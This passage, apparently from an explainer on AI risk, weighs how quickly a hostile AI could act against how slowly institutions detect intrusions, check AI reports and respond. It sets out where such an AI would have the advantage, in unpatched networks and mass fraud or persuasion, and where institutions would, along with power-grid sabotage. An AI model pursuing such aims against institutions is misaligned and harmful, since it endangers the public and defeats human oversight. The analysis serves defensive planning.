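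Late reporting delays every step that follows. Kutscher found that organizations discovered 52% of intrusions themselves, up from 43% the year before. SecurityWeek adds that outsiders informed the victims in 34% of cases. A victim who relies on an outsider can't respond until that person notices the intrusion and decides to report it. By the time an organization realizes something is wrong, it may no longer have the evidence. Many keep records of network activity for 90 days, which is too short to show how an intruder got in a year ago.

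Dependence on the AI itself is probably the hardest weakness to fix. AI already writes most of the approved code at Anthropic, and American commanders have used Claude to help choose targets. If an institution suspected such a system, it might have to slow down a lot while it investigated. It would also need a way to check the system's reports without relying on a copy of the same model. Keeping people and older software able to do essential work would help, but it costs money every year, even when nothing goes wrong.

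### Where each side has the advantage

A fast AI has its clearest advantage when attacking computer networks full of old, unpatched flaws. Each attempt takes little effort and returns a result quickly, while an organization may take weeks to patch a flaw. A fast AI is also well suited to online fraud and persuasion. Although people answer at their own pace, it can approach thousands of them at once and drop those who refuse.

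Institutions do better where the AI has to build something large or keep many people on its side. A chip factory takes years to build, and its owner can see who is using it. Courts and elections are slow too, but an AI that wants a favorable ruling or a friendly government has to wait for them. Institutions also have the advantage over systems they can disconnect or have verified, provided they did the necessary work beforehand.

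Many physical assets depend on networks, however. An intruder could use a power company's computers to damage, in an afternoon, equipment that takes months to replace, even if the company owns its generators and guards its gates. Such a company may benefit more from being able to run its generators by hand than from responding faster to the intruder.
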